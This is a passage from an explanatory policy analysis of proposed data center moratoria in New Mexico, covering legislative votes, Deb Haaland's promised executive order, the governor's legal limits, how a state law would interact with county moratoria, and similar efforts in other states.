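That vote is a bad sign for the moratorium, because some senators who opposed a bill that only regulated data centers' power will presumably be reluctant to halt construction altogether. Republicans held only 16 of the 42 Senate seats, so at least four Democrats must have voted against the bill. Michael Padilla, the Democratic majority whip, said large projects could bring the state $165 billion to $400 billion in economic activity and feared that the bill would drive them away, according to the Albuquerque Journal.

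### The case against a statewide pause

Republicans at the August hearing focused on the economic cost. Senator Jay Block asked whether the sponsors had formally analyzed the investment, construction jobs and tax revenue the state might lose. They had not, but said they would do any necessary analysis before the session. Block's question was fair, since the sponsors were criticizing Doña Ana County for making a large decision without enough public information.

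Representative Joshua Hernandez preferred clear rules on water and transparency to a pause, Salas reported. He asked where everyone's cat pictures would go without data centers. He meant that people will keep storing data, so a moratorium might send the buildings and jobs to another state.

The sponsors want rules too, so their disagreement with Hernandez is mostly about what developers may do while the state writes them. Without a pause, a company could win approval under the old rules and build a campus that lasts for decades, but during a pause New Mexico might lose projects that would easily have met the new rules. A short moratorium with a firm deadline would reduce that loss, and exempting small data centers would reduce it further.

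Laurie Williams, a senior vice president at PNM, the state's largest electric utility, gave legislators another argument for accepting data centers. She said large customers could help pay to modernize the grid and meet the renewable energy targets, leaving households with less of the cost, according to News From The States. She added that growth must protect existing customers.

Her argument applies only to data centers that buy power from a utility and pay the full cost of serving them. A campus that runs on its own microgrid contributes much less to the public grid. The Spaceport project would have been in between, with some solar panels but most of its electricity purchased.

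### The governor's role

Deb Haaland, the Democratic nominee to replace Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham, told Source NM in July that she supported a moratorium while the state drafted regulations. The Republican nominee, Gregg Hull, took a different position, according to News From The States.

Haaland went further on September 17, announcing an eight-point plan and support for a moratorium on new large-scale data centers, Jones reported in *Haaland's eight-point plan takes aim at New Mexico's data center boom* (2026). She promised to sign an executive order on her first day in office, without waiting for the legislature. The order would pause construction and development until legislators approved regulations, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Deb Haaland backs data center moratorium on 'day one'* (2026). She also had to defend taking money from a data center company, according to ICT's *New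 Mexico Dem governor nominee Haaland announces data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

These accounts all predate the November 3 election and describe a campaign promise, not a signed order. They also do not make clear whether the pause would apply to Project Jupiter, which is already under construction. A pause on "new" data centers probably would not, but a pause on construction might.

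A New Mexico governor can direct the agencies they control, including the Environment Department, but can't make new law for private landowners. In *State ex rel. Taylor v. Johnson* (1998), the state supreme court ruled that Governor Gary Johnson could not overhaul the welfare system without the legislature. An order requiring agencies to review data center permits more carefully would be fairly safe from legal challenge. Developers would have a good case against an order to ignore applications that state law requires agencies to decide.

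At the Spaceport, however, a governor's opposition could be more effective than Sierra County's moratorium. If a governor persuaded the Spaceport Authority's board not to seek a sublease, that could stop a data center there before the proposal reached the land commissioner.

An open-ended order would also give data center companies a reason to help pass the bill, since the pause would last until legislators passed regulations. Without an order, companies that are happy with the current rules would gain from delay.

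### How a state law would affect the county moratoria

A state moratorium could bind private landowners without the doubts raised about Sierra County's. It could also cover companies on state trust land, though legislators should state this explicitly in the law to avoid a dispute like the one over the Spaceport.

The law could affect the county measures in several ways, depending on how legislators write it:

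- **It could extend them.** A state pause that outlasted a county's would keep large projects on hold after the county's expired. It would also cover counties and cities that never adopted one.
- **It could leave them in place as stricter local rules.** If the state paused only projects above 20 megawatts, for example, counties could continue to pause smaller ones.
- **It could override them.** Legislators could set uniform standards and bar counties from adding their own, which would probably appeal to developers.
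- **It could strengthen them.** Legislators could expressly give counties the power to impose data center moratoria, or even to regulate private projects on state land.

If the law did not address local rules, a court would have to decide whether they conflicted with it. A county would face the greatest legal risk if it banned something that state law allowed. In 2015 a federal judge struck down Mora County's ban on oil and gas drilling partly for that reason. A temporary pause is easier to defend than a ban, but it would become harder to defend if a county kept extending it after the state had finished its rules.

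Even if the legislature passes the bill, Socorro County may need to extend its moratorium, which is due to expire around June 9, 2027. Most New Mexico laws take effect 90 days after the session ends, which in 2027 would be in mid-June. Grant County's moratorium would last until October, and the two 18-month moratoria until about the end of the year or shortly after.

Legislators could avoid the wait by declaring an emergency, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats hold 26 Senate seats, two short of that threshold, and the microgrid vote suggests that not all of them would vote for one.

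Sierra County therefore can't safely leave the work to the state, because the bill could fail, exclude small data centers or expire before the state's framework is ready. Sandy Jones's plan to influence the legislature by acting first still makes sense, but the county would have more to offer legislators if it studied its water and power needs before they met.

### Moratoria outside New Mexico

If New Mexico's legislators attempted a statewide moratorium, they would be following other states. Fifteen states considered bills to pause data center approvals in their 2025–26 sessions, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that the North Dakota Legislature cites. The bills varied widely; New Hampshire's would have lasted one year, while Oklahoma's would have prohibited construction until November 2029, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

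Most state moratorium bills stalled. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. Salas's August article mistakenly lists Maine among the states that have a moratorium. On June 4, New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on state permits for data centers above 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul held a signing ceremony on July 14, and Senator Bernie Sanders said that day that a once "radical" idea was becoming a reality in places like New York, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

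Local governments have moved faster. By late July, the Bipartisan Policy Center had counted 54 local moratoria, nearly three months before Grant County adopted its own. A county commission can pass a moratorium at one meeting with two or three votes, as Sierra County's did, while a state bill has to get through two chambers and past a governor.

A developer has sued Hill County, Texas, over its moratorium, which the county's own attorney said it lacked the power to impose. Texas counties have only the powers that state law gives them, and those include little control over land use. New Mexico counties have broader powers, so Sierra County would be in a stronger position than Hill County if a developer sued.
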